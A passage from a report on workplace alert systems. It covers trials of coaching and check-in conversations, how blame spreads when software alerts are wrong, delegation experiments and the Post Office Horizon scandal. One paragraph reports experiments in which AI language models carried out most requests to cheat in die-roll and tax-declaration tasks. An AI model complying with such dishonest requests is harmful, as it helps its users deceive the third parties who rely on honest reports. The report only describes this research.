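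Unlike the lights, coaching also involved supervisors watching the clips, which they had agreed not to do at other times. Drivers may therefore have improved because they knew the boss was looking, rather than because of the conversation. The improvement in severe driving continued after coaching stopped, which suggests that drivers had formed new habits, but the cameras were still in the cab and drivers may not have been sure that nobody was watching. For seat belts, the advantage over the control group was no longer statistically significant after coaching stopped. The coached drivers had barely changed, driving unbelted in 14% of clips during coaching and 15% afterwards, while the control group had improved from 40% to 25%.

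Supervisors did not coach every driver they should have. Of the 292 drivers who had at least one severe clip during the coaching period, 258 (88%) had at least one recorded session. At one site the figure was 52%. This measure is generous, because a driver with ten severe clips and one session counts as coached. The sessions were private, so the researchers do not know what supervisors said. The researchers measured risky behaviour rather than crashes because the supplier, which feared legal liability, did not score collisions.

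The NIOSH study's control group is still a big improvement on earlier research. Bell and colleagues cite an uncontrolled study of long-haul truck drivers in which risky driving fell by 37% at one company and 52% at another after coaching. In the NIOSH control group, the share of severe clips fell by 22% without any individual feedback. A before-and-after comparison would have included that fall in the estimated effect of coaching.

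### Conversations from a weekly list

Coaching a driver is meant to correct something the driver did, whereas a conversation with someone who may quit is meant to change how they feel about the job. In *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, Wu and Liu (2021) tested conversations of this second kind in 157 stores of a large spa chain in China. The average store had 43 employees, most of them massage workers, and about 13% of workers quit every month.

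The researchers randomly divided the stores into three groups of 52 or 53, balanced for quit rates, revenue and size. In two of the groups, managers who led teams of 10 to 20 received a list of names each week for 26 weeks from April 2019, and had to talk privately with each person on it for 15 to 20 minutes. One group's lists were random, while the other group's lists named the workers who had scored lowest in the previous week's mood survey. Staff answered the survey in the company's app, one question every one to three days. The third group carried on as before.

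The mood lists work much like wellbeing or quit alerts, but they are based on workers' own reports and use no machine learning. Managers were strictly required to follow up with a conversation. They chose from suggested questions about family, hobbies, work and colleagues, then submitted a written log, which research assistants graded. Their training stressed that the purpose was to show care, not to monitor performance. Managers completed over 99% of the conversations, 22,822 in all. That is about eight a week in each store, or two to three hours of management time.

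The table compares each group with the control stores. The last four rows are in standard deviations, which measure how much workers' answers typically vary, and higher numbers are better for workers. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Random list | List of unhappy workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers quitting each month | −13.9%* | −7.9% |
| Store revenue | +6.6%* | +0.1% |
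| Job satisfaction | +0.10* | +0.19* |
| Opinion of managers | +0.22* | +0.14* |
| Freedom from stress | +0.06 | +0.11* |
| Mental health | −0.01 | +0.13* |

The 13.9% is a relative reduction, equal to a fall of 1.8 percentage points from a monthly rate of about 13%. In a later version of the paper, which Wu and Liu wrote with Huayu Xu, the estimated effect of the two kinds of list together is 1.7 points, or 13%, compared with 1.4 points, or 11%, in the 2021 version. In both versions, the estimated reduction in quitting is larger for random lists.

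That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. One result was significant and the other was not, but the two may not differ significantly from each other, and Wu and Liu report no test of the difference. The difference is about 0.8 percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of at least 1.6 points either way, so the list of unhappy workers could have been the better one. The trial gives good evidence that regular conversations reduce quitting, but it does not show whom managers should talk to.

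The list of unhappy workers did better on wellbeing. By the same rough calculation, its advantage in mental health is probably not due to chance, although the table has six outcomes, so one such gap could still be luck. An employer who wants to help people in distress would choose the wrong list by relying on the headline result about quitting.

The revenue result is hard to interpret. Wu and Liu attribute it to the lower cost of replacing staff, but cheaper recruitment would increase profit, not revenue. A store with more of its positions filled could serve more customers, as one manager they interviewed said, but customer visits did not rise. Attendance and sales per worker also did not change significantly with either list.

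The trial's public registration, *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2019), lists quitting as the first main outcome, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing the final results. However, they registered the trial on 5 June 2019, two months after the conversations had begun.

### Do workers see a targeted conversation as selfish?

Wu and Liu explain the advantage of random lists with a signalling model, in which people judge someone's hidden motives from their actions. In the model, some managers care about their staff, and others care only about the team's results. Caring managers talk to anyone, while selfish managers see no point in chatting with contented workers and speak only to those whose performance could improve.

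In the researchers' example, 30 of every 100 managers are caring and the other 70 are selfish, a fifth of workers are struggling, and each manager has time to talk to a tenth of the staff. If each manager has 100 workers, a caring manager has ten conversations, on average two of them with struggling workers, while a selfish manager has all ten with struggling workers. Across the 100 managers, struggling workers have 60 conversations with caring managers and 700 with selfish ones. A struggling worker whose manager comes to talk should therefore put the chance that the manager cares at 60/760, or about 8%, down from 30% beforehand. A contented worker whose manager comes to talk can be certain that the manager cares, because a selfish one would not have come.

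In the model, a worker who gets a conversation gains

*μ*²/2 + *μβq*,

where *μ* is how much the worker can improve, *β* is how much workers care about their manager's motives, and *q* is the chance the worker gives to the manager being caring. The example sets *β* at 2, and *μ* at 0.4 for struggling workers and 0.2 for the rest. The bigger the gain, the less likely the worker is to quit.

| Worker | What the worker concludes | *q* | Gain |
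|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | Manager is probably selfish | 8% | 0.14 |
| Contented | Manager is certainly caring | 100% | 0.42 |
| Struggling | Nothing | 30% | 0.32 |
| Contented | Nothing | 30% | 0.14 |

If workers draw conclusions about why their manager is talking to them, contented workers gain three times as much as struggling ones, and choosing workers at random works better than targeting those who are struggling. The result reverses if workers draw no such conclusions, and targeting struggling workers works better. The explanation therefore depends on workers noticing how their manager chooses whom to talk to.

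In the trial, workers did not know that the lists existed, and managers did not know how the company had produced the names. Managers in both groups were following instructions, so their choices were not evidence of their characters. Workers could still have formed the wrong impression, for example if a manager always turned up after a bad week. But the average worker had only about five conversations in six months, so there was little chance to notice a pattern.

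Wu and Liu's most direct evidence comes from a survey of 4,031 workers in April 2020, seven months after the trial's last month of conversations. They asked half of the workers why a manager might talk to them when they were "down or unproductive", and the other half why a manager might talk to them at random. Of those asked about random conversations, 55% thought the manager genuinely cared, compared with 47% of the other group. Workers also rated a manager lower when told that the manager's motive was the team's productivity (3.47 out of 5) than when told it was care for the worker (3.89).

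These answers make the theory plausible, but the questions spelled out the manager's timing or motive, which workers might not work out unaided. The phrase "down or unproductive" also brings up performance, while the trial's lists used only mood. And the opinion that workers on the targeted lists had of their managers rose compared with the control stores, but by less than in the random group.

A simpler explanation is that random lists reached more people. Each week managers spoke to about a fifth of the staff. If the names are random, nearly 60% of workers will have at least one conversation in four weeks. If the list names unhappy workers and the same people are unhappy every week, the share could be as low as 40%, even with the researchers' limit of two conversations per worker per month. If a first friendly conversation helps much more than a second, the random list would prevent more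 resignations even if no one thought about motives.

### Respectful meetings in Seattle

The Seattle trial tested whether a sergeant's respectful treatment of officers would carry over to how officers treated the public. In *Promoting Officer Integrity Through Early Engagements and Procedural Justice*, Owens, Weisburd and colleagues (2016) based the trial on procedural justice, the idea that people judge an authority by how fairly it treats them as well as by what it decides.

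Every two weeks, a statistical model scored each serious recent incident for the risk that an officer would use force, suffer an injury or become the subject of a complaint. The score depended mostly on nearby events in the previous 30 days, such as emergency calls and injuries to officers, and slightly on the officer's own sick days, overtime and second jobs. The researchers ranked the officers in each precinct by their riskiest incident and selected roughly the top 12%. Most of these officers had done nothing wrong. They worked in places and at times where encounters tended to go badly, so the score reflected their assignments more than the officers themselves.

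The researchers then randomly assigned the selected officers to a meeting or to a control group, in 12 rounds between April and October 2013. They assigned 241 officers to meetings, and 221 meetings took place. Before the ranking, they had excluded officers the department thought unlikely to cooperate, so the results may not apply to the people a supervisor would find hardest to talk to.

Each meeting was meant to last 20 to 30 minutes. The sergeant asked the officer to describe a recent encounter with a member of the public, using open questions and letting the officer set the pace. The sergeant pointed out moments when the officer could have listened or explained more, and afterwards asked for criticism of how the sergeant had run the meeting. A lieutenant sat in to make sure the sergeant followed the method. The meeting was not disciplinary, and the officer could end it early.

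In the week after a meeting, officers were about 26% less likely than the control group to resolve an incident with an arrest. Over six weeks, they were 12% less likely. They handled as many incidents as before, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 7% in overall activity, so the officers had not simply withdrawn from police work.

The officers also used force less often in the longer run, but the report gives inconsistent figures for the reduction, over 50% in its abstract and over 30% in its executive summary. *Can You Build a Better Cop*, the journal article about the trial, also reports fewer arrests and less use of force.

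CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's online guide to what works in criminal justice, reviewed the journal article and reached a less favourable conclusion. It rated the programme "No Effects" because arrests were not significantly lower at six weeks and most other outcomes did not change, though it accepts that use of force was significantly lower at six weeks. The rating reflects the number of unchanged outcomes more than a finding that the meetings were useless. Several of those outcomes measured how active officers were, which the researchers had hoped would stay the same.

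Complaints did not fall, but the trial could hardly have detected a change. Officers received an average of 0.003 complaints a week, so 221 officers would, on average, receive about four in total over six weeks. Owens and colleagues say their estimates are consistent with both a large rise and a large fall. A department that judged such meetings by complaints alone would need a far bigger trial.

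Fewer arrests are not necessarily an improvement either, since some arrests are needed. The researchers found no single alternative that officers used instead, though there were signs that they helped the public more at first and issued more citations later. The control group had no meeting, so the results can't separate the effect of respect from the effect of spending any half-hour discussing work with a sergeant. A replication would help, and Arnold Ventures' *Can Procedural Justice Help Police Boost Morale and Improve Public Trust* describes one by some of the same researchers.

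### What to talk about, and how soon

In each study the benefit was related to the subject of the conversation. Drivers watched themselves driving without a seat belt and then wore it more often. Spa workers talked about their families and problems, and fewer of them quit, but their sales did not change. Seattle police officers discussed how they had treated a member of the public and then made fewer arrests. A manager who wants an employee to drive more safely should probably discuss a specific example of their driving, while general friendliness may be enough to persuade someone to stay in the job.

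No study gave similar employees two different kinds of conversation, so any comparison of their effects is an inference from three very different workplaces. In the spa trial, workers whose conversations received high grades for quality were about 1.8 percentage points less likely to quit in a given month. But the assistants based those grades on managers' written logs, and managers who write careful logs may also treat staff better in other ways.

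Evidence on timing is even weaker, because none of the researchers randomly varied the delay. The NIOSH supervisors aimed to meet drivers within the week. The spa managers spoke to workers in the week after the survey. In Seattle, meetings took place an average of 14 days after the notice, and only 43% took place within a week. The incident could have happened up to two weeks before the notice.

Wu and Liu found that among workers with low survey scores, those who had a conversation within two weeks of being upset were 3.4 percentage points less likely to quit that month, or 5.0 points in the stores with lists. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. A worker who is upset on Monday and resigns on Wednesday has almost no chance of a conversation first, and so counts as someone who quit without one. Workers who had prompt conversations would therefore show lower quit rates even if the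 conversations had no effect.

Managers still have practical reasons to talk to staff soon after an alert. At the spa chain, more than half of new workers quit within three months, so if a manager waits a month, some of the people on the list will have left. Memory also fades, which gives managers more reason to hurry when they have no recording to show. A driver can watch a clip, but an officer asked about a routine call from three weeks ago has to remember it. Bell and colleagues suggest that supervisors might coach more often and sooner if each session took less time and effort.

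The effect may also need renewing. In Seattle, the difference in arrests was smaller over six weeks than after one week, although officers who had several meetings did not improve more than those who had one. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2021) reports a similar decline in a retail chain, where the chief executive asked the managers of randomly chosen stores to "do what they can" to stop people quitting. Quitting fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, then the effect faded, but it returned after a reminder. The managers, who had no list or script, spent more time on staff and less on customers, and sales did not change.

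### Which employees to talk to

In the Seattle study, arrests fell most among officers with lower risk scores. The researchers had assumed, as an employer might, that the officers with the highest scores most needed a conversation. Over six weeks, the effect was about half as large for officers whose scores were half a standard deviation higher. The researchers suggest that officers in less dangerous places deal with more minor offences, where they have a real choice about whether to make an arrest.

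A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, not how much a conversation would reduce that likelihood. Suppose one worker has a 40% chance of quitting, which a conversation would lower to 38%, and another has a 15% chance, which it would lower to 10%. The first has the higher score, but a conversation would reduce the second worker's chance of quitting by more than twice as much. To rank employees by how much a conversation would help, an employer needs more than records of who quit in the past. It also needs to have tried conversations with some employees and not others, as these researchers did.

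Liu, who works at the Rotman School of Management, similarly says in an article from the school that directed attention helps retain the individual employee, but that the benefit did not show up in the organisation's overall quit rate.

If managers talk only to employees with alerts, the invitation to talk can also be unwelcome. Karen Amendola, one of the Seattle researchers, told Arnold Ventures that officers usually expect something bad when a sergeant calls them in. During the trial, officers were confused about why their sergeants wanted to discuss "small stuff", because these meetings normally followed serious incidents. The few who returned comment cards said they were pleasantly surprised by the tone. If managers regularly talk to everyone, an employee has less reason to take a conversation as a sign of trouble.

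A supervisor who has video of a driver texting at the wheel should speak to that driver rather than to a randomly chosen colleague. The NIOSH study had no group of randomly chosen drivers, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from picking the right people, but both the supervisor and the driver could at least see why the driver had been picked. A manager who receives a low mood score may not know what is wrong. The spa trial suggests that an employer whose main concern is workers' mental health should still send the manager to the unhappiest people first. For an employer that mainly wants fewer resignations, there is no good evidence that using a list of unhappy workers is better than talking to the whole team.

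## Who is held responsible when an alert is wrong or ignored?

Even managers who regularly talk to their staff will sometimes punish someone over a false alert or ignore a correct one. Several people usually contribute to such a mistake, and over a quarter of the managers in the OECD survey said it was unclear who was accountable when one happened. The employee and the line manager are likely to take most of the blame because they are closest to the mistake, while the people who chose the software and its settings are harder to link to any one case. In experiments, people who delegate an unfair decision to someone else avoid much of the punishment for it. The evidence is mixed on whether delegating to software shifts blame in the same way.

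### The people behind one decision

Suppose a haulage firm dismisses a driver whom software has scored as a crash risk. The table lists the people who had a part in the decision, what each would typically know and what each could have changed.

| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | How the software calculates scores and how it performed in tests | The calculation, and how much of it the alert explains |
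| Whoever set the cut-off | How many alerts each setting produces, if they checked | The balance between false alerts and missed cases |
| Personnel department | The driver's file, and the results of other alerts if managers report them | The procedure, and whether a dismissal goes ahead |
| Line manager | The driver, the route and the recent workload | The response to this alert |
| Senior manager | Budgets, staffing and accident costs | How much time managers have, and whether the firm uses the software at all |

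No one involved knows enough to judge the alert alone. If it flags a driver for hard braking, the line manager can find out that the driver's route passes four schools, which would explain the braking, but may not know that only 14% of the alerts are correct. The vendor may know how often the software is wrong but knows nothing about the driver. If the firm kept the product's default cut-off for triggering alerts, it may even be unclear who set it.

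This is an example of the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, and each can blame someone else. Committees and government departments had this problem long before software. Software adds contributors who work for another company and may have made their choices before the driver joined the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

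Involving more people does not necessarily make each of them less to blame. If reading the driver's file would have led the personnel department to stop the dismissal, its failure to read the file is just as serious even if the line manager was also careless. But a driver who wants an explanation has to find out whom to ask, and may get five partial answers.

### A false alert that ends in dismissal

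The details of this example and the next are invented. The driver receives three alerts in two months. The vendor's guide says scores are for guidance only. An analyst at the firm set the cut-off low because the operations director wanted to catch every dangerous driver. The director also told managers to close each alert within five days. The line manager, who supervises 40 drivers, recommends dismissal without asking about the route. The personnel department checks that three alerts are on file and approves the dismissal.

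When software wrongly flags a safe driver as a risk, the driver takes the blame first and may be the only person who does. If the firm dismisses the driver, the error is hard to discover, because the driver can't build up the years of safe driving there that would prove the software wrong. The firm may even count the case as a success, since the driver never crashed one of its trucks.

If the driver appeals and wins, attention will probably turn to the line manager, whose name is on the recommendation. The others have better excuses, because the vendor warned customers not to rely on the score alone, the analyst and the personnel department followed instructions, and the director never dealt with this driver. The line manager deserves some of the blame, since a ten-minute conversation would have revealed the schools. But the low cut-off and the five-day deadline made such a mistake likely,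 and will have the same effect on the next manager if the firm changes nothing else.

### A correct alert that nobody answers

The software then sends an alert about another driver, who has been working while exhausted. The line manager has 20 unopened alerts and doesn't read this one. Two days later the driver falls asleep at the wheel and injures a cyclist.

When an accident follows an ignored alert, the accident suggests that the alert was correct, and the system's log shows when the alert arrived and that nobody opened it. Ignoring a correct alert can therefore leave much better evidence of a manager's mistake than acting on a false one. In the earlier model of a manager's choice, this kind of imbalance leads managers to act even on weak alerts.

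Blame will probably fall on the driver, who knew about the exhaustion, and on the line manager. An investigator who looks only at the alert about this driver may find the manager's inaction inexcusable. It is easier to understand alongside the other 19 alerts, about 16 of which were probably false. But the false alerts don't excuse the manager entirely, because responding to a fatigue alert takes only a phone call and a tired driver can kill someone.

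The director's responsibility depends partly on what the line manager reported. If the line manager had warned the director about the backlog, the director knew of the danger and had the power to reduce it. If the line manager said nothing, the director can claim not to have known, but that would be a poor excuse for a director who introduced a safety system and never asked how many of its alerts went unanswered.

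### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main examples come from industry and aviation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it and had chosen not to shut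 the reactor down, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners.

A line manager usually has more control than those operators had, because the manager can ask the employee what happened before acting. A manager who had time to ask and didn't is at fault. Elish's idea fits better when the employer makes a proper response nearly impossible, for example by sending more alerts than anyone could investigate, and then blames the manager for missing an important one.

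The person closest to the failure may also be the employee. A driver who crashes after the firm ignored a fatigue alert is closer to the accident than the manager is. A warehouse worker who has to explain a gap in the work record caused by a faulty scanner is in a similar position, although the harm is usually much smaller.

### Can nobody be responsible?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because neither can predict what it will do.

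Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the lift had changed its own settings in use.

Few alerts about employees fit this description well. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct the rules in systems that store them explicitly. Anyone can read a threshold rule such as three complaints in 90 days, so whoever chose it can explain and change it. A predictive score from a neural network comes closer to the description, because nobody can see why one employee scored higher than another just by reading the model. Even then, the employer can count how many past alerts were correct. A firm that knows 86% of its alerts are false can foresee that many of the dismissals based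 on them will be unjust, even if it can't tell which ones.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check the machine's conclusions and accept responsibility for them, but rejects this for a program that diagnoses cancer because the program is meant for places with no expert. With alert systems, a manager is usually available to accept responsibility for a score, but may have no way to check it.

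Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap can reply that a gap inside a firm is an organisational choice. The firm decided to buy the software, where to set the cut-off and whether to record what happened after each alert. It can always name someone to answer for the results. This reply is strong, partly because being answerable differs from being guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability and in people's active responsibility for preventing harm. An operations director could have to explain a wrongful dismissal and prevent another without being guilty of the original mistake.

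A firm can name the wrong person when it tries to fill the responsibility gap. If it makes each line manager responsible for every alert but gives them no time to investigate and no power to change the alert cut-off, it creates a moral crumple zone, where managers take the blame for a system they barely control. The person it names needs enough knowledge and authority to do something about the problem.

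Who pays for a mistake is partly separate from who is to blame for it. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A firm can likewise compensate a driver for a wrongful dismissal before it has worked out whose mistake it was. If it waits, the driver bears the loss in the meantime.

### Letting someone else decide

Experiments let researchers measure how blame shifts when one person delegates a decision to another. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from other players. In a second version, the only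 delegate available to A was a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time.

The table shows the average number of points that receivers took from A and B after an unfair split.

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Taken from A | Taken from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to B possible | A | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Delegation to B possible | B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
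| Delegation to a die possible | A | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Delegation to a die possible | The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

When A delegated to B, most of the punishment shifted to B and the total hardly changed. When A delegated to the die, A still received most of the punishment, but the total fell by about a quarter. That drop is what one might expect if people see a responsibility gap, where nobody is blamed for part of the outcome.

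A players made use of this, and 56% delegated to B when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

In a firm, the senior manager is roughly in A's position and the line manager in B's, while software is a little like the die. The results suggest that a senior manager who wants to avoid blame should leave the final decision to a line manager instead of letting the software make it. Firms therefore have a selfish reason, as well as good ones, to keep a human in charge of responding to alerts. The comparison is imperfect, because B chose freely and profited from the unfair split, while a line manager gains little from a wrongful dismissal.

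Blame can also move to someone who had no real choice. In an experiment reported in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who left the choice to this intermediary still received less punishment than those who chose unfairly themselves, and the intermediary received more than when the other player chose directly. A line manager is in much the same position when an alert is false and the only options are a final warning and dismissal.

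Delegating only the announcement of a decision seems to have the opposite effect. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell receivers about an unfair split. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily if the news came from the spokesperson. The researchers attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the message. A director who decides on a dismissal and sends a line manager to announce it may therefore make things worse for both of them.

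### Why the last person to act looks most responsible

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair outcome. This measure explained differences in punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. They estimate that A's decision to delegate raised the chance of an unfair split from roughly 33% to 34%, and that B's decision raised it from 34% to 100%. By this measure, B had about 98% of the responsibility.

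A similar calculation shows why a wrongful dismissal looks like the line manager's fault. Suppose that 10% of safe drivers receive a false alert and that 5% of the drivers who receive one are dismissed because of it. Before any alert, a safe driver's chance of being dismissed because of a false one is 0.5%. Suppose also that the personnel department approves 80% of the dismissals that managers recommend.

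| What has happened so far | Chance that the driver loses the job | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | |
| The software sends a false alert | 5% | 5% |
| The line manager recommends dismissal | 80% | 75% |
| The personnel department approves | 100% | 20% |

By this measure, the line manager bears three-quarters of the responsibility and the alert accounts for only a twentieth. But the measure is calculated for one driver at a time. In the earlier example of 1,000 staff, the software sent 98 false alerts, which at this rate would lead to about five wrongful dismissals. A stricter cut-off produced 20 false alerts, which would lead to one. The person who chose the looser cut-off raised each safe driver's risk of dismissal by only 0.4 percentage points, but that choice accounts for about four of the five wrongful dismissals.

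The looser setting might still be the right one, because it missed four dangerous drivers instead of eight. Someone who investigates a single dismissal will tend to find a careless manager, and is less likely to notice the cut-off than someone who counts all the dismissals. An employer that investigates only individual complaints will therefore tend to blame its line managers too much and the people who set up the system too little.

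### Can software take the blame?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests that people can avoid some blame by delegating a task to software. The researchers asked 149 people in Germany to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The participant whose payment depended on this choice could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

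After a failure in the machine group, participants who had delegated to the algorithm received an average bonus of €1.30, significantly more than the €0.85 for those who had relied on their own answers. In the human group, the averages were €0.83 for those who had delegated and €0.73 for those who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. All four averages were rewards, so participants who delegated to the algorithm got a larger bonus rather than a smaller fine.

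The researchers conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. However, they tested the effect of delegating separately in each group and did not test whether it was larger for machines. The two effects differ by about €0.35, and a rough calculation from the published p-values gives a margin of error of about €0.53 either way. The result is therefore weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces punishment more than delegating to a person. Participants did not seem to expect that it would, since the share who delegated to the algorithm (56%) was not significantly higher than the share who delegated to a person (46%).

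Delegating to a person brought little leniency in the German experiment but a great deal in Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich experiment. Two differences in design could explain this. In Zurich, the delegate deliberately chose an unfair split, and receivers could punish the delegate directly. In the German experiment, the delegate only got a puzzle wrong, and the affected participant could change only the delegator's pay.

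A manager who receives an alert gets information or advice but still has to decide, whereas the people who delegated in these two experiments gave up the decision. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) tests a closer situation, in which people receive advice before deciding. Its participants punished selfish decision makers who had been advised to be selfish less than those who had received no advice, and punished those who had been advised to be generous more. They considered decision makers who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who followed a person's, but did not punish the two groups differently.

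If these results carry over to workplaces, a manager who dismisses someone on the software's recommendation can expect some leniency. Albright supposed that Kentucky's judges expected the same. A manager who ignores a correct warning would be treated more harshly than one who never received it. It would make little difference whether the recommendation came from software or a colleague.

People may also feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with a computer, whatever others think. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment with 399 people. Some chose alone between an equal split and a selfish one. Others shared the choice with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who shared the decision with a person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome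 than those who decided alone. Sharing it with a computer had about the same effect. The difference between the two shared conditions was only two points, with a margin of error from about nine points in one direction to four in the other. Guilt and the number of selfish choices did not differ significantly between them either.

An earlier version of the study, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The 2018 version still finds one difference: people felt more responsible for a human partner's payment when a computer was making that partner's choice. This is understandable, since the partner had no say.

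These findings are compatible with the German experiment, because Kirchkamp and Strobel asked people about their own feelings, while Feier and colleagues measured how others treated the decision-makers. A manager could feel relieved that the software shared the decision and still face the employee's full anger. The computer in the 2018 study chose each option as often as people had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Software that managers can't understand might affect their feelings of responsibility differently.

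### Asking software to do what one would not do oneself

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people for the die rolls they reported, one cent for a one, up to six cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls, so participants could lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

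| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Participants who used the dial never had to say that they wanted the machine to lie, and an employer setting up an alert system could avoid stating its intentions in the same way. A personnel director who wants alerts to count absences caused by a disability has to write that into a threshold rule, where others can read it and object. A director who asks a vendor for a score that reduces the cost of absence may get much the same alerts without having asked for them. Having to write the rule makes the director easier to hold responsible and may also discourage them from asking for such alerts.

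A human subordinate can refuse an improper instruction. In other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people carried out about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% of such requests in a task about declaring income for tax and 95% in the die task. Explicitly prohibiting cheating lowered the models' rates, and newer models may behave differently. The experiments measured cheating for small sums, not blame, so they are evidence of how an unfair alert system might come about, but not of who would be held responsible for it.

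### The Post Office Horizon case

In an extreme, well-documented case, the British Post Office trusted its Horizon software over the people it accused. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, was accounting software, not AI, and most sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were self-employed contractors, not employees. But a shortfall in Horizon's accounts worked much like an alert, because it indicated to the Post Office that a particular person's branch was missing money.

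Many of the shortfalls were false. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the public inquiry's finding that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, 236 people went to prison, and the Post Office wrongly suspended thousands of others or ended their contracts. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result.

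The sub-postmasters were in a moral crumple zone. They used Horizon every day and were closest to the missing money, but they had no control over the software. One died hours after investigators alleged that £179,000 was missing from his branch. The NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* quotes his widow as saying that he never had the chance to prove his side.

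The case is a poor example of a responsibility gap, however, because people in the organisation had the knowledge that the sub-postmasters lacked. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Fujitsu employees also knew of bugs.

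The Post Office was also better placed than any sub-postmaster to notice a pattern, because it could see shortfalls at many branches. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall might suspect an assistant or a counting mistake, but so many apparent thefts by people the Post Office had trusted to run its branches should have led it to test the software.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is difficult to say who was most at fault. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and admitted mistakes, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Whether trust is a good excuse depends on what warnings reached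 her and what she could have asked. The inquiry has examined what senior executives knew and when, according to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

Those who ran the Post Office have faced consequences much more slowly than the sub-postmasters did. Volume 1 of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers the victims' suffering and compensation and leaves fault to a later volume. By then the police were investigating more than 45 people, but they are waiting for the complete report before recommending charges. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave the earliest possible date for the complete report as September 2026, which is 27 years after the first wrongful conviction, and described even that date as unlikely.

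## What does the law require of the person who answers an alert?

Laws on automated decisions place almost all their duties on the employer, so a line manager who takes the blame for a bad decision may not have broken any of them. Most of these laws require an employer to involve a person in serious decisions such as dismissal, but few specify what that person must do. The European Union's rules for platform companies such as Uber are the most demanding. The company must provide a competent person who can overrule the software, give written reasons for the decision, and offer the worker someone to discuss it with. Employees of other companies have weaker protection, and some of the rules meant for them will not apply until December 2027.

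### The EU's ban on decisions by software alone

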